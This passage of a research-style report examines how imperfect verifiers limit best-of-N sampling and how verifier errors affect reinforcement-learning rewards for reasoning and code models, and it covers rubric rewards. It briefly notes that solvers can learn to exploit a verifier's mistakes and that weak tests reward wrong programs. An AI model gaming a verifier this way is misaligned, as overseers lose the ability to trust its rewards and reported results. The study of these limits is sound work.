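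We can also use the formula to calculate how much a second check helps. In the earlier example, the forward check accepted 20% of incorrect solutions and the backward check accepted 15%, while each rejected 5% of correct ones. Suppose again that 20% of the candidates are correct.

| Rule | Accepted solutions that are right |
|---|---|
| Forward check only | 54% |
| Backward check only | 61% |
| Both, errors fully overlapping | 61% |
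| Both, errors with a correlation of 0.39 | 73% |
| Both, errors independent | 88% |

How far the errors overlap makes a difference of 27 points.

### Why more candidates stop helping

Suppose a system draws N candidates, picks one at random from those the verifier accepts, and gives no answer if it accepts none. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses this arrangement. Each candidate passes with probability s = pt + (1 − p)f, so the system returns a right answer with probability

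(pt/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The second factor is the chance that at least one candidate passes, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor doesn't depend on N, so the product can't exceed it however large N gets. The table gives the percentage of right answers when 20% of the candidates are right and the verifier accepts 90% of those.

| Candidates | 10% of wrong ones accepted | 2% accepted | None accepted |
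|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 5 | 53.9 | 61.0 | 62.9 |
| 10 | 65.8 | 81.5 | 86.3 |
| 20 | 69.1 | 90.7 | 98.1 |
| 100 | 69.2 | 91.8 | 100.0 |

With the 10% error rate, going from 20 candidates to 100 adds about a tenth of a point. With five candidates, the 2% verifier is almost as good as one that never accepts a wrong solution. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves that the shortfall is at most N times f. A test with few candidates can therefore make two verifiers look alike even though one has a much lower ceiling.

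*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) studied these limits in programming, where the verifier is often a set of unit tests and some wrong programs pass every test.

If a program can compare the answers, a vote among the accepted candidates can exceed the ceiling. In the 69% case, most of the accepted candidates share the right answer, so with enough of them the vote would almost always be correct. In the harder case above, however, 84% of the accepted candidates are wrong, and the vote fails if many of them share a wrong answer.

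Accuracy can fall as the number of candidates grows, so returning the one with the highest score can be worse than choosing at random. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is wrong but scores above every right solution. The chance of drawing at least one such candidate is about 1% with 10 candidates, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. This could explain the fall in accuracy that Cobbe and colleagues saw in 2021.

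A verifier that guides the solver step by step can go wrong before the solution is finished. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2026) show in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that errors that look harmless can build up as the solver writes, and that letting the solver backtrack makes the search more robust.

### Which way verifiers err

*Checking the Checkers*, the October 2026 review of 58 studies, distinguishes programs that compare a final answer with a known one from language models that judge a response against the known answer. The programs' errors are mostly rejections of right answers, while the language models mostly err by accepting wrong ones. In one comparison on MATH-500, a program rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. AgentV-RL and BiVerify judge solutions without the known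 answer, which should be harder.

One exception is a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Error rates also change with the solver. As solvers got stronger, the share of wrong solutions that one verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17%, so an error rate measured on one solver's work can be badly out of date for the next. The same verifier rejected 49% of right answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest.

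The answer-comparing programs usually supply the labels for training and testing verifiers. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote known answers without changing their meaning and tested four such programs on them. The programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one widely used program in its default setup, 93% of the failures came from spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. Another program allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted answers that were off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more. In the counting problem, it would accept 53,921 in place of 53,922.

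### Verdicts as training rewards

When a solver trains on a verifier's verdicts, the verifier's mistakes become mistakes in the reward. If the verifier rewards a share f of wrong solutions and t of right ones, the average reward for a right solution exceeds that for a wrong one by

J = t − f

The verifier that accepts 90% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones has J = 0.8, the difference between the two rates. In theory, when errors are random, the speed of learning is proportional to J, and learning stops when J reaches 0. The type of error can also matter. *Checking the Checkers* reports an experiment on code in which two kinds of noise both gave J = 0.3. The solver scored 16.0 when most of the errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8 with no noise.

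Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs, with unit tests supplying the reward. Each time a problem came up in training, they chose at random whether to reverse every test result for the whole group of attempts at it. With up to 20% of the groups reversed, the average score stayed within one point of training without noise. It was two points lower at 30% and dropped substantially at 40%. The uncertainty is larger than the one- and two-point differences. At 20% noise, for example, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

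Reversing all the rewards in a group does limited damage because GRPO compares attempts only within their group. In the earlier example with six right verdicts and two wrong ones, the advantages were +0.58 and −1.73. Reversing all eight rewards changes them to −0.58 and +1.73. If this happens 20% of the time, the average advantages are +0.35 and −1.04, which have the correct signs and 60% of their normal size.

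Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, so the errors tended to cancel out. A real verifier may make the same mistake every time. When they replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted the test results, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and to 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. They ran the experiment only once with each verifier.

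Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested persistent errors directly by training a 1.5-billion-parameter code model on 250 programming tasks in two ways. One version was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, which accept some wrong programs every time. The other was rewarded for passing a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Both versions trained for 400 steps, with five repetitions.

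On new tasks, the model trained with the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with an upper bound of 0.75. The weak tests had inflated the training reward by 8.4 points without a matching loss of ability. Zhang also examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that the stricter tests would have failed. About 48% were actually wrong, and the rest would have failed because of problems with the stricter tests. The share of such programs didn't grow during training, and the model had written the same kinds of wrong program before training began.

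Persistent errors did little harm here, but the models were small and the training was short. Solvers can learn to exploit a verifier's mistakes, and training can then stall or make the solver much worse. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that the harm depends more on whether the solver can learn to produce the responses the verifier wrongly rewards than on how often the verifier errs.

### Rewarding the method with rubrics

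A reward based only on final answers always gives full credit to a solution that reaches the right answer through a miracle step. Mang and colleagues tried to fix this with rubrics. For each problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed what a sound solution must do, such as checking that a divisor isn't zero or proving a pattern instead of extending it from a few cases. The rubric had to be fair to any valid method. A small reward model, trained to imitate Gemini's grading, then used the problem and the rubric to score the solution from 0 to 10.

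One solver was trained with this rubric score as the reward and another with a reward for right answers. After 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, the rubric-trained solver had found a soundly reasoned right answer on 62.6% of the problems, compared with 26.7% for the other. The rubrics also helped the solver find right answers to more problems when the reasoning was not counted (83.9% compared with 57.9%).

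The mix of lucky solutions changed as well:

| Flaw behind a right answer | Answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle step | 175 | 50 |
| Unchecked condition, such as dividing by a possible zero | 232 | 113 |
| Unproved assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Error that can't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Mang and colleagues attribute the increase in the last row to longer solutions, which leave more room for small slips.

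The rubrics may not account for all of the improvement. Gemini supplied both the rubrics and the example scores, so the reward model also learned from a much stronger model's judgment. Mang and colleagues didn't test Gemini's scores without rubrics because of the cost. Gemini also judged the final results, although a human check found no sign that it favoured the rubric-trained solver. Even with a rubric, the reward model isn't reliable. Among the solutions with right answers that it scored 10 out of 10, 17.6% had faulty reasoning.

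*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies rubric items to individual reasoning steps, with separate items for recommended steps, common mistakes and valid alternative approaches.

### The untested part of two-way verification

The main results for AgentV-RL and BiVerify count right final answers, so they give little evidence of how well either system catches bad reasoning behind a right answer, which is what the forward check is specifically meant to do. AgentV-RL's training labels were based only on final answers, which may even have taught it to accept such reasoning. Of the solutions BiVerify accepted immediately, 81% had right answers, but many of those could have reached them through flawed reasoning.

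The closest evidence concerns Qwen3-4B, the model that AgentV-RL starts from. When Mang and colleagues described the six types of lucky solution to it and asked it to find such solutions, its F1 was 0.55, compared with 0.38 for a process reward model and 0.69 for their rubric model. Nobody has reported whether AgentV-RL's planning and training improve on Qwen3-4B's score.

ProcessBench already has the data needed to compare forward and backward checks directly. It contains 1,700 solutions with right answers, and experts found a wrong step in 521 of them. A backward check that only substitutes the answer should accept nearly all 1,700, while a good forward check should reject the 521 and accept the other 1,179. Running each check alone and then both together would show how many flawed solutions the forward check catches and how many sound ones it rejects.
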